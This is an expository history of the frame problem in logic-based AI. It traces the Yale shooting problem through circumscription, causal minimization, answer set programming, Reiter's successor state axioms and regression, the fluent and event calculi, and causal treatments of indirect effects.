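Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), tested axioms like McCarthy's on a story with three events. A man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. Later papers call the man Fred and the example the Yale shooting problem, after the university where Hanks and McDermott worked. In McCarthy's notation, their four axioms are:

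1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. holds(p, s) ∧ ¬ab(p, e, s) → holds(p, result(e, s))

Under Axiom 3, a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. Axiom 4 is the inertia default. Waiting appears in none of the axioms. It stands for a period when nothing of interest happens, so every fact should persist through it.

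Let S1 be the situation after the loading, S2 the situation after the wait, and S3 the situation after the shot. Without circumscription, the axioms entail that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but nothing about S2 or S3. Circumscribing *ab* was supposed to determine what else holds in each situation.

### Two minimal models

Two models compete:

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
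|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality in the story | ab(alive, shoot, S2) | ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

In the intended model, the gun is still loaded at the end because no axiom makes firing unload it. In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and Fred survives.

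Both models are minimal. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it is not loaded in S2, a fact that was true in S1 has ended, so by axiom 4 the wait was abnormal. Every model therefore has at least one of these abnormalities, and each of our two models has only one. Circumscription prefers one model to another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here neither set contains the other, so circumscription cannot choose. Counting abnormalities would not help either, since there is one on each side. (Axiom 3 also makes it abnormal to shoot in S1, immediately after loading, but that is so in every model.)

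Circumscription entails only what is true in both models. It therefore entails that Fred is alive until the shot, but leaves open whether he is alive afterward.

Hanks and McDermott were surprised, because the known cases of conflict between defaults, such as the Nixon diamond, involved two rules with opposite conclusions. The shooting story has a single default, but applying it to one event blocks its application to another. If we assume that the wait was normal, we can prove that the shot was abnormal, and if we work backward from a normal shot, we can prove that the wait was abnormal.

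Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with Reiter's logic, using a default that things are not abnormal, and when they used McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. They also got it when they replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time. They concluded that all three logics were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

### Preferring late changes

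In the intended model, the abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called such models *chronologically minimal*, and in 1986 he, Henry Kautz and Lifschitz each proposed a logic that could select them. Shoham's logic minimizes what is known about each situation, starting with the earliest. Lifschitz's *pointwise circumscription* minimizes a predicate one case at a time. A formula specifies the order and can put earlier situations first.

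In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz numbers the instants of time. The gun is loaded and the man is alive at time 1, and the shot comes at time 3. A fact is *clipped* at the instant it becomes false. One model is at least as good as another if each of its clippings either also occurs in the other model or comes after some clipping that only the other model has. In the intended model, "alive" and "loaded" are both clipped at time 4, since in Kautz's version the shot empties the gun. In the unintended model, only "loaded" is clipped, at time 2 or 3. The intended model is better despite having more clippings, because they all come after one that only the unintended model has. Kautz wrote a second-order formula for this preference and used it to prove that the man is dead at time 4.

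Hanks and McDermott were dissatisfied with such replies. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to any set of axioms that would minimize predicates in the right way. These replies instead required someone to decide which conclusions were right, find a criterion that produced them and encode it as an axiom. They thought that such axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". But a preference for late changes is at least a general rule that can be applied to every story, and it would be a good reply if it gave the right answers in other stories.

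Preferring late changes does not always work, as Kautz himself showed with an example. He parks his car in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. His method implies that the car was there until the last possible moment before he found out, but there is no reason to prefer a theft five seconds before he looked out of the window to one five minutes after he parked. Kautz thought that preferring late changes often works because causes come before their effects, and that a proper treatment needed a richer theory of causation. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, would accept priorities based on time as a temporary expedient, but he also pointed out that we sometimes reason about the past from the present.

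Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, use a "murder mystery" to make the same point. Fred is alive, someone shoots and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead, so the gun was obviously loaded. But a preference for late changes implies that Fred survived the shot and died while the gunman waited, so the gun was not loaded. Preferring *early* changes in such cases puts his death at the shot, but according to Baker and Ginsberg it still does not follow that the gun was loaded. They also doubt that practical problems would divide neatly into predictions and explanations.

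### Minimizing causes

Another reply was to write down what causes what and then minimize the causes. Haugh (1987), in *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection*, and Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, both did this without any special ordering by time. In a simplified version, the axioms about causes are:

- causes(load, loaded, true)
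- causes(shoot, alive, false), provided that the gun is loaded

A fluent changes only if the action causes it to change, and we circumscribe *causes*. If the gun became unloaded during the wait, we would have to add causes(wait, loaded, false) to the two causes on the list. The new set properly contains the original one, so the model is not minimal. In the original story, a model could avoid one abnormality by accepting another. Here, unloading the gun does not remove a cause, because shooting is on the list whether or not the gun is loaded when someone fires it.

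This approach also solves the murder mystery. If the gun was not loaded, something else killed Fred, and we would need a new cause.

A drawback is that effect axioms are no longer enough. We must express the facts as causal statements, and some causes are hard to list because they follow from other facts. Suppose we add a fluent *dead* and the rule that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We want it to follow that shooting causes him to be dead. But in another minimal set of causes, loading the gun kills him, so he is already dead before the shot and the shot no longer has to make him dead. Baker and Ginsberg reported several suggestions for excluding this possibility and found none completely satisfactory.

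### Letting the result of an action vary

Andrew Baker, at Stanford, kept McCarthy's inertia default but changed what may vary in circumscription. Usually, the two models being compared have the same situations but can differ in whether the gun is loaded in S2. Baker fixed the facts in each situation and let the models differ in which situation an action leads to. According to a review of his paper *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, he also needed an axiom guaranteeing that every consistent situation exists.

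The unintended model, in which waiting unloads the gun, is not minimal. We can change the function *result* so that waiting in S1 leads to a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, such as S1 itself. The wait is then normal. The shot becomes abnormal, but this doesn't add to the total, because axiom 3 already made shooting in S1 abnormal even though nobody fired then. The changed model therefore has strictly fewer abnormalities.

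The existence axiom prevents another mistake by guaranteeing a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Without one, loading the gun could only lead to a situation in which he is dead.

Baker and Ginsberg list two drawbacks of this solution. It introduces an ordering by time, and varying a function conflicts with the usual assumption that different names stand for different things. In their own version, abnormality belongs to a *state*, meaning a combination of fluent values, however the state came about. Shooting is abnormal in the state where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, whether or not the story ever reaches that state, so making the gun unload itself doesn't avoid an abnormality.

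Their version also solves the murder mystery and handles some indirect effects. When someone moves a block, the program infers that the block has left its old place, because a block can be in only one place at a time. In the stolen car problem, it sensibly leaves open when the car disappeared, because it counts "waiting while the car is parked" as a single abnormality no matter when the car disappears.

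However, this version needs a complete description of each state, and a planner often has only partial knowledge. Kartha (1996), in *On the Range of Applicability of Baker's Approach to the Frame Problem*, showed that Baker's own approach gives the expected results for predictions about deterministic actions. It can fail for nondeterministic ones. For example, if the effect axiom for a coin toss specifies only that the coin lands heads or tails, minimizing abnormality implies that it always lands the same way up as before.

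### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott meanwhile drew a much broader conclusion. His *A Critique of Pure Reason*, circulated in 1986 and published in 1987, attacked "logicism", the program of writing down common-sense knowledge as axioms before deciding how a machine will use it. In a review, Reichgelt (1987) listed McCarthy, Hayes and "indeed Drew McDermott himself" among those who had adopted this position. McDermott now argued that the program wrongly assumed that a large part of thought is deduction. One of his examples was working out from an empty soda cup what had happened to it. He also considered and rejected several defenses of logicism, including nonmonotonic logic.

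*Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with replies. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him, although the two had developed a nonmonotonic logic together. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott did not go far enough in describing the problems with logic. They compared him to a child who has good reasons to think there is no Santa Claus but hopes someone will find a flaw in those reasons. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, called him "too reasonable a fellow" to have become more opposed to logic than its old opponents.

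McCarthy called the paper a "recantation" but was not discouraged. He had never expected the logical approach to be easy, and wrote that he would pursue it even if things were as gloomy as McDermott thought, "largely because that's what I know how to do". In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986), he added that his group had already produced two formalisms that solved the problem of Fred's death. He agreed that deduction alone could not explain the empty cup, but insisted that it was necessary. He predicted that people who tried to replace logic would end up reintroducing most of it.

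McCarthy also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, because no formalism was general enough. The shooting problem is better evidence for this difficulty than for McDermott's claim about deduction. Someone who writes four short axioms can work out all the minimal models by hand and see that one is wrong, but someone with a large store of common-sense axioms cannot, and may never notice the unwanted models.

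### The default that nobody had tested

Hanks and McDermott's conclusion about default logic was broader than their test supported. Lifschitz pointed out that they had used a default about McCarthy's *ab* and had never used Reiter's frame default, which applies directly to the facts and doesn't mention abnormality.

But switching to the frame default would not have been enough on its own. Suppose we write the effect of shooting as an ordinary implication, "if the gun is loaded in S2, Fred is not alive in S3". A program could apply the frame default to Fred first and conclude that he is alive in S3. The implication then entails that the gun was not loaded in S2, which blocks the default for the gun. This set of conclusions is an extension by Reiter's definition, so the theory still doesn't settle whether Fred dies.

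The remedy is to write effects as rules that work in only one direction. In the following program, the numbers stand for S1, S2 and S3, the arrow means "if", and the comma means "and":

- loaded(1)
- alive(1)
- ¬alive(3) ← loaded(2)
- loaded(2) ← loaded(1), not ¬loaded(2)
- alive(2) ← alive(1), not ¬alive(2)
- alive(3) ← alive(2), not ¬alive(3)

The last three rules are instances of the frame default. Unlike ¬, the word "not" means only that the program cannot derive something. For example, the fourth rule lets the program conclude that the gun is loaded at 2 if it was loaded at 1 and the program cannot derive that it is unloaded at 2.

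No rule leads to ¬loaded(2), so the gun stays loaded. The third rule then gives ¬alive(3), which blocks the last rule, and Fred is dead. If we guess instead that Fred is alive at 3, the program still derives loaded(2), because its rules can't be used to infer an unloaded gun from his survival. It then derives ¬alive(3), which contradicts the guess.

McCarthy had learned in 1986, from an example of Lifschitz's, why the direction of an implication matters. Blocks A, B and C are on a table, and someone tries to put A on B and then B on C. If the first move succeeds, the second fails, because A is now on top of B. But this implication is logically equivalent to "the two moves do not both succeed", which treats the moves alike. Minimizing abnormality therefore also allows a model in which the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy concluded that one must either distinguish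 between the two sides of the implication or use a notation that is explicit about causes. Haugh and Lifschitz wrote causes into the axioms, while logic programs distinguish between the two sides.

### Answer set programming

The programming language Prolog already had rules with a "not" of this kind. To evaluate "not p", Prolog tries to prove p and treats "not p" as true if it fails. *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz 2012) gives 1987 as the year of the discovery that such rules correspond to Reiter's defaults. Prolog was therefore already a partial implementation of default logic in 1980, but no one then thought to use it as one.

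In 1990 Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz extended the rules to include both kinds of negation. They defined an *answer set*, which is essentially an extension reduced to simple facts and their negations.

Prolog cannot always find the answer sets. Given the two rules "p ← not q" and "q ← not p", it tries to prove p by failing to prove q, and q by failing to prove p, until it runs out of memory. *Answer set solvers*, which appeared from 1997 on, can find the answer sets in such cases. A solver first replaces the variables in the rules with particular names and simplifies the program. It then searches for answer sets with methods developed for satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. For these two rules, the solver clingo reports two answer sets, one containing p and the other q.

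A solver can reason about the past by search, even with one-way rules. In the murder mystery, we let the gun be either loaded or unloaded and discard every answer set in which Fred is alive at the end. Only answer sets with a loaded gun remain. For the stolen car, we can let a theft occur at any time while the car is there. The solver then finds a separate answer set for each possible time and does not favor the latest. The program must state that cars can be stolen, since otherwise it has no answer set.

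Planning works similarly. The rules describe a sequence of times, the solver chooses the actions, and an answer set in which the goal is true contains a plan. Texas Tech University and the company United Space Alliance used this method in a decision aid for the Space Shuttle, the RCS/USA Advisor, in 2001. The Reaction Control System maneuvered the Shuttle in space, and the program checked whether it could still do so after several of its parts had failed. One rule, slightly simplified, is:

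holds(value(w, x), t + 1) ← holds(value(w, x), t), not ¬holds(value(w, x), t + 1)

Under the frame default, a wire w that has the value x at one time keeps that value at the next unless the program can derive otherwise.

Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch. The program's rules about the circuits determine what else changes, and the frame default keeps everything else the same. Lifschitz says the developers did not use a rival method, which generates the missing frame axioms from a list of each action's effects, because it is hard to extend to indirect effects. The Advisor is good evidence that the frame default works on a complicated device, but its developers could consult engineers who knew how the parts were connected. Nobody has a comparable description of the everyday world that the Advice Taker was supposed to reason about.

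## Successor state axioms

In 1987 Andrew Haas found a way to handle much of the frame problem in classical logic. His method does not require withdrawing conclusions, which default logic, circumscription and answer set programs all allow. For a given change, Haas listed the actions that could have produced it. If none of them occurred, the change did not happen. These lists take the place of frame axioms, which each name an action and a fluent that it leaves unchanged.

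### Explaining every change

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, named such formulas *explanation closure axioms*. His first example, adapted from Haas, concerns a robot that can let go of an object only by putting it down or dropping it. In Reiter's notation, where do(a, s) replaces result(a, s), the axiom is:

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

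Suppose the robot is holding object B and walks across the room. If it no longer held B afterward, the successor state axiom would imply that walking across the room was the same action as putting B down or dropping it. *Unique names axioms*, which state that actions with different names are different actions, rule this out, so the robot still holds B. The successor state axiom also shows that the robot keeps B when it paints a wall or flips a switch, so this one axiom replaces the separate frame axioms for all these actions.

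We can turn the axiom around to read "if the robot is holding x and does anything except put it down or drop it, it is still holding x", which looks like a frame axiom. Schubert stresses a difference. A frame axiom infers that nothing changed from the action that occurred, whereas explanation closure infers it from the actions that did not. This matters when there are several agents. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, q may go out while p is looking up the number, so the frame axiom that a lookup leaves q at home is false. It is still true that q leaves home only by going out. (If actions can overlap, the closure axioms need a more complicated form, because a single step may then contain several actions.)

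Explanation closure also avoids some unwarranted conclusions. Suppose a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, the robot drops object C, and nobody knows whether C is fragile. Schubert's closure axiom, that an object breaks only if the robot drops it, correctly leaves open whether C broke. Minimizing abnormality or causes would imply that C did not break and hence that it was not fragile. If we know that C broke but not what the robot did, the axiom implies that the robot dropped it.

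Schubert argued that the closure axioms are about as long as the effect axioms, since adding them roughly means changing "if" to "if and only if". He admitted he could not make this claim fully precise, because it depends on how people naturally describe actions. Someone still has to write the closure axioms, and Schubert regarded them as facts about a particular domain that no general rule could always derive from the effect axioms.

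Edwin Pednault, who worked on planning in the late 1980s, contributed a way to generate frame axioms mechanically. For each action and fluent, one writes down the conditions under which the action makes the fluent true and those under which it makes it false. If these conditions are complete, the fluent keeps its value in all other cases. For example, if dropping y breaks x only when x is y and is fragile, then:

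¬broken(x, s) ∧ (x ≠ y ∨ ¬fragile(x)) → ¬broken(x, do(drop(y), s))

Pednault's method derives this axiom mechanically, so nobody can forget to write it. But the method still produces two frame axioms for every pair of an action and a fluent, one for keeping the fluent true and one for keeping it false. Reiter combined the mechanical derivation with the closure axioms, which cover all actions at once. He published the result in 1991 in a volume honoring McCarthy.

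### Deriving the axiom

Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, use an example in which objects break and robots repair them. Leaving out the robot, the effect axioms are:

- fragile(x) → broken(x, do(drop(x), s))
- nextto(b, x, s) → broken(x, do(explode(b), s))
- ¬broken(x, do(repair(x), s))

The second axiom means that a bomb b breaks anything next to it when it explodes. First, we replace the particular actions with a variable a and collect everything that can make *broken* true into one condition, γ⁺, and everything that can make it false into another, γ⁻:

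- γ⁺: (a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ nextto(b, x, s))
- γ⁻: a = repair(x)

The three effect axioms now become two:

- γ⁺ → broken(x, do(a, s))
- γ⁻ → ¬broken(x, do(a, s))

So far we have only rewritten the original axioms. Next, we assume that both lists are complete, which gives two explanation closure axioms:

- ¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, do(a, s)) → γ⁺
- broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, do(a, s)) → γ⁻

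This assumption adds information that the effect axioms do not contain.

We can now work out exactly when x is broken after a. It is broken if γ⁺ holds, by the first effect axiom. It is also broken if it was broken before and γ⁻ does not hold, by the second closure axiom. There is no other possibility. If x is broken after a but was not broken before, γ⁺ must hold. If x was broken both before and after, γ⁻ cannot hold, because then a would have repaired it. Therefore:

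broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻)

Written out in full, this is:

broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ nextto(b, x, s)) ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

For any fluent F, the *successor state axiom* has the form:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

A fluent is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. This formula entails all the effect axioms only if γ⁺ and γ⁻ never hold together. In the example, the unique names axioms guarantee this, because no drop or explosion is a repair.

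Now let a be a telephone call. It is not a drop, an explosion or a repair, so the formula reduces to broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ broken(x, s). The program has derived both frame axioms for telephone calls from a formula that does not mention telephones.

The completeness assumption makes it harder to add facts later. Suppose we learn that hammering an object breaks it, and add broken(x, do(hammer(x), s)). The old successor state axiom implies that hammering doesn't change whether x is broken, so x must already have been broken in every situation. That contradicts the axiom about repair. We have to remove the successor state axiom and derive a new one from the longer list of effects. A program can do this automatically, but only outside the logic. McCarthy's Advice Taker was supposed to accept such additions as new premises.

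### Fred and the gun

For the Yale shooting problem, Hanks and McDermott's axioms about loading and shooting become two successor state axioms:

- loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
- alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Nothing in the story unloads the gun, so the first axiom has no γ⁻. The gun is loaded in S1, after the loading. S2 is do(wait, S1), so the first axiom implies that the gun is still loaded in S2. The second axiom implies that Fred is alive in S2 but dead in S3, after the shot. The model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait violates the first axiom, so there is no need to choose between minimal models.

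The axioms also solve the murder mystery, in which Fred is alive at first, and someone shoots, waits and finds him dead. Waiting doesn't affect whether Fred is alive, so he was dead right after the shot. By the second axiom, a shot kills him only if the gun is loaded, so the gun was loaded.

Hanks and McDermott had complained that finding the right circumscription required already knowing which conclusions it should produce. Schubert answered that explanation closure expresses these preferences among conclusions directly. It produces the right answer about Fred because the person writing the axioms has specified that only certain actions, which do not include waiting, unload a gun.

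The answer also depends on the story being complete. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, imagines adding that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the shot. This is true of any story, so it gives no information, yet it makes a reader less sure that the gun stayed loaded. Since adding a tautology cannot remove a conclusion in any reasonable logic, Schubert concludes that readers had been relying on the narrator to mention everything relevant. His own version, which uses explicit times, therefore has an axiom listing what the gunman did and when. With such axioms he solved Sandewall's collection of about a dozen test problems, and he needed to go beyond monotonic logic for only one variant of one problem.

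### How many axioms

Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom for each fluent and one *precondition axiom* for each action, specifying when the action is possible. For example, someone can repair an object if and only if it is broken and there is glue. The earlier example, with 1,000 fluents and 100 actions, needs 1,100 of these axioms, compared with up to 200,000 frame axioms under Pednault's method. It also needs about 5,000 unique names axioms, but a program can generate these or treat different names as referring to different things.

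Replacing many short axioms with a few successor state axioms is an improvement only if the new ones are not enormous. Brachman and Levesque argue that a successor state axiom's length is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, and that this number is usually small. In the example, the 500 changes average one for every two fluents. The axioms do get long when many actions affect the same fluent. If everything a robot does can make a noise, the axiom for whether the room is quiet has to cover every action, but the effect axioms would have to list those effects too. With an everyday fluent like whether a kitchen is clean, the greater difficulty is that nobody could be sure a list of the actions that affect it was complete.

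### Histories and regression

Reiter also redefined a situation as a finite sequence of actions. When Sandewall and Reiter (1997) opened a debate among researchers in *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, Reiter insisted, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." S0 is the empty history, and do(a, s) is the history s followed by action a. Picking up block 1 and then block 2 leads to a different situation from picking them up in the other order, even if the world looks the same afterward.

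The situations form a tree that starts at S0. Reiter's axioms for the tree resemble the usual axioms for the whole numbers, except that a number has one successor and a situation has one for each action. No two branches meet, and do(wait, S1) is a different situation from S1 because it is a longer history. This rules out Baker's solution to the shooting problem, in which waiting in S1 could lead back to S1.

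Hayes objected that Reiter's version was so different from the original that it was misleading to call both the situation calculus. He also thought the original, which he had helped invent, suited a world in which only the robot can move and nothing else is happening. Reiter replied that a history can include actions by others, such as a dog eating the sandwich that a robot is supposed to fetch. In the stolen car problem, the car's absence contradicts the axioms if the history contains only waiting, so the history has to include a theft.

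Because a situation's name lists the actions that led to it, a program can answer questions about the situation by *regression*. The program replaces a fluent in a situation do(a, s) with the right-hand side of the fluent's successor state axiom, which mentions only s. It repeats this until the only situation left in the question is S0.

Suppose someone repairs a vase V and then drops it. Is it broken? The question is whether this is true:

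broken(V, do(drop(V), do(repair(V), S0)))

1. The last action is drop(V), which is neither an explosion nor a repair. The axiom for *broken* therefore reduces the formula to fragile(V) ∨ broken(V, do(repair(V), S0)).
2. The remaining action is repair(V), which is neither a drop nor an explosion, so the first two parts of the axiom are false. The third part requires that the action is not repair(V), so it is false too. This leaves fragile(V).

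The vase is broken at the end if and only if it is fragile. Whether it was broken at the start makes no difference, and the program derives this result without that information.

Regression also tests whether a sequence of actions is possible. In an example from Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), Bill registers for a course, drops it, and then tries to drop it again. A student can drop a course only if he is enrolled in it. Regressing this condition through the first drop gives "false", so the sequence is impossible.

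Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that regression is sound and complete, meaning that a sentence about a later situation follows from the whole theory exactly when the regressed sentence follows from the facts about S0 and the unique names axioms. Defining the tree of situations requires second-order logic, but checking the regressed sentence requires only first-order logic. That check can still be hard, or even undecidable, if the initial facts are complicated enough.

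Reiter and his colleagues at Toronto based a programming language, GOLOG, on these axioms. The name comes from "Algol in logic", and the language develops McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 idea of writing strategies as programs. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, a program tells a robot to keep moving blocks from the table to the floor until none are left on the table. GOLOG first deduces a sequence of actions that would complete the program, then passes the sequence to the robot. With two blocks on the table, it finds a plan of four actions. If the robot knows only that one or the other block is there, GOLOG may find no definite sequence.

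### Why "sometimes"

Reiter's title describes "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains the "sometimes": the solution covers only simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and are represented without reference to time. There must also be no *state constraints*, which are general rules about the world that give actions indirect effects beyond those in the effect axioms.

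A coin toss shows why outcomes must be definite. Its effect axiom, heads(do(flip, s)) ∨ tails(do(flip, s)), gives no condition for landing heads that we could put in γ⁺. In the 1997 debate, Soutchanski suggested treating any action with an uncertain outcome as two actions performed together, one by the person and one by nature. For example, when someone takes a coin from a pocket, nature's action determines the coin's value. Each action has a definite result, and the only uncertainty is which action nature performs. Researchers are still extending the method. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) adapts regression to questions about which action caused an outcome when outcomes are uncertain. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) does the same for what an agent knows about causes.

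Complete lists can be impossible to write even in a simple world. In Schubert's example, a robot goes to an object x and ends up next to it, but it may also end up next to other objects near x, depending on its path. The robot can therefore come to be next to an object without going to it, and an accurate if-and-only-if condition would require a detailed account of the path. We can still write a closure axiom that the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes to that object or to something near it. This is enough to prove that the robot does not end up next to a distant object. Schubert admired Reiter's axioms but for this reason kept his own effect axioms and closure axioms separate.

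Schubert also replied to the common complaint that closure axioms fail as soon as the world gets more complex. In a simple world, a wall changes color only if someone paints or wallpapers it, but real people also spray, tile and panel walls. Schubert pointed out that effect axioms are fallible too, since the paint may have dried out, and that few researchers apologize for writing that a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred. The comparison is fair for a small, controlled setting. In a larger one, closure axioms are more likely to fail than effect axioms, because each must hold for every action, including those its author has never heard of, rather than for just one.

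### Updating the whole state at once

Successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one, since a program must still infer separately that each fact persists through each action. Regression limits this work to the fluents mentioned in the question. Brachman and Levesque judge that planning with a general theorem prover and these axioms is rarely practical. They attribute this partly to the need to prove what does not change, but more to the lack of direction in the search. For instance, a prover may commit to moving a particular box before checking which box is easiest to reach.

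Thielscher derived a new version of the *fluent calculus* from successor state axioms. Researchers had devised the original about a decade earlier, largely to reduce the work of carrying unchanged facts from one situation to the next. His example is a murder in which a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. The tea was not poisoned beforehand, so the milk must have been.

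Thielscher first considers axioms that each cover one action and all fluents, instead of one fluent and all actions. If we have a complete list of what is true at the start, a single axiom produces the complete list for the next situation. But a detective trying to find out whether the milk is poisoned does not have a complete list.

The fluent calculus therefore represents the whole state of the world as a term, joining fluents with the symbol ∘, and lets a variable stand for the unknown part:

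State(S0) = Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z

Here z contains everything else that is true, and a further condition excludes Poisoned(Tea) from it. A *state update axiom* specifies what an action adds to the state and what it removes. If the milk is poisoned and the tea is not, mixing them gives:

State(do(mix, S0)) = State(S0) ∘ Poisoned(Tea)

Everything in z carries over in this one step, including fluents that nobody has identified. If the milk had not been poisoned, mixing would have left the tea harmless and the aunt would have survived her drink. She died, so the milk was poisoned.

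This is close to STRIPS, with its add and delete lists, but the update is now a logical equation and the program does not need a complete description of the world. The approach adds some work, because the program needs axioms for rearranging the fluents in a state, whose order must not matter, and may have to consider separate cases when it does not know whether an action's condition holds. Schubert addressed the amount of computation differently, arguing that explanation closure can justify the STRIPS strategy of leaving old facts alone until something changes them, so a program can use that strategy and still reason soundly.

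### Events on a timeline

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the *event calculus* in 1986, with databases particularly in mind. It does without situations and places events at points in time. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives its central axiom as:

HoldsAt(f, t2) ← Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)

A fluent is true at a given time if an earlier event made it true and no event in between ended, or "clipped", it. If someone loads a gun on Monday and no event unloads it before Friday, a program can conclude in one step that the gun is loaded on Friday, without working through a series of situations. The program still has to check each fluent separately.

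In Shanahan's version of the Yale story, someone loads the gun, sneezes and shoots. The central axiom alone does not determine whether Fred dies, because the sneeze might unload the gun. Shanahan therefore circumscribes the effects of actions, so that actions have only the effects the axioms require. He separately circumscribes events, so that only the events mentioned happen. Because the circumscription of effects does not depend on the story, it rules out models in which the sneeze unloads the gun and Fred survives. For most such examples, the result is the same as turning each list into an "if and only if", and Shanahan compares it to Reiter's solution. Because circumscription completes the lists, someone can add a new effect as a separate formula without rewriting the old ones.

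The two calculi suit different tasks. The event calculus describes one course of events, so it is convenient for a story with dates, gaps or overlapping actions. To plan with it, a program has to look for events that would explain how the goal came true. In Reiter's calculus, the branches of the tree represent alternative plans, and a program can compare them in a single formula. Lifschitz gave the example of a formula stating that the number of emails he has sent today will be the same whether his next one goes to Sandewall or to Reiter. He could see no counterpart to it in languages with explicit time.

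In the 1997 debate, Hayes called the frame problem an artifact of the situation calculus and asked why people in other fields were not troubled by it. Reiter answered that planning programs avoid it by assuming complete information, which robots do not have. Shanahan's example also counts against Hayes, since the event calculus has no situations and still needs an assumption to conclude that a sneeze does not unload a gun.

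## Indirect effects and failed actions

Reiter's solution leaves out state constraints, so it does not cover the indirect effects that follow from them. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, uses the example of a suitcase with two latches and a spring. The suitcase opens whenever both latches are up:

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → open(s)

Suppose L1 is down, L2 is up and the case is closed, and someone lifts L1. We expect the case to spring open, but the rule would also hold if the case stayed closed and L2 snapped down. Each outcome involves exactly one change besides the lifting of L1, so assuming that as little as possible changes doesn't help us choose between them.

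The formula does not determine which fluent must change either, because it is logically equivalent to "if L1 is up and the case is closed, L2 is down". It only rules out one combination of values.

An earlier example of Lifschitz's has the same difficulty. A light is on exactly when its two switches are in the same position, so flipping one switch could change the light or move the other switch. According to McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, Lifschitz dealt with this in 1990 by applying the inertia default to the switches but not to the light, whose state then follows from theirs. This doesn't work for the suitcase, because an open case should stay open when someone lowers a latch, and without the inertia default for *open* it might close by itself.

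### Giving rules a direction

Lin concluded that rules about the truth values of fluents are too weak, and added a predicate for causation. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which need not be specified, causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule about the suitcase becomes:

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Under further axioms, lifting a latch causes it to be up, and a fluent has whatever value something causes it to have. Lin minimizes *Caused* while holding the values of the fluents fixed, then adds the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to have a particular value. Nothing in the axioms causes L2 to go down, so it stays up and the case opens. Haugh and Lifschitz had minimized causes in 1987, but their causes were actions, while Lin's version also lets one fact cause another.

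McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced constraints with *causal laws*. The law φ ⇒ ψ means that whenever φ is true, there is a cause for ψ being true. To test a possible next state, we collect:

- the facts that are the same as before the action;
- the action's direct effects;
- the right-hand side of every causal law whose left-hand side is true in the new state.

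The new state is acceptable if these together entail exactly the facts in it. If S is the old state, S′ the new one, E the direct effects and D(S′) the results of the causal laws, the condition is:

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ∪ D(S′) entails L}

Here L stands for any fluent or its negation. For the suitcase, the law is up(L1) ∧ up(L2) ⇒ open. In the state where the case opens, L2 is up as before, L1 is up as a direct effect, and the law accounts for the open case. In the state where L2 snaps down, the case is closed as before and L1 is up, but nothing accounts for L2 being down, so we reject that state. If we had added the original rule as an ordinary premise, it would have entailed that L2 is down, and we would have accepted the state even though nothing causes L2 to go down.

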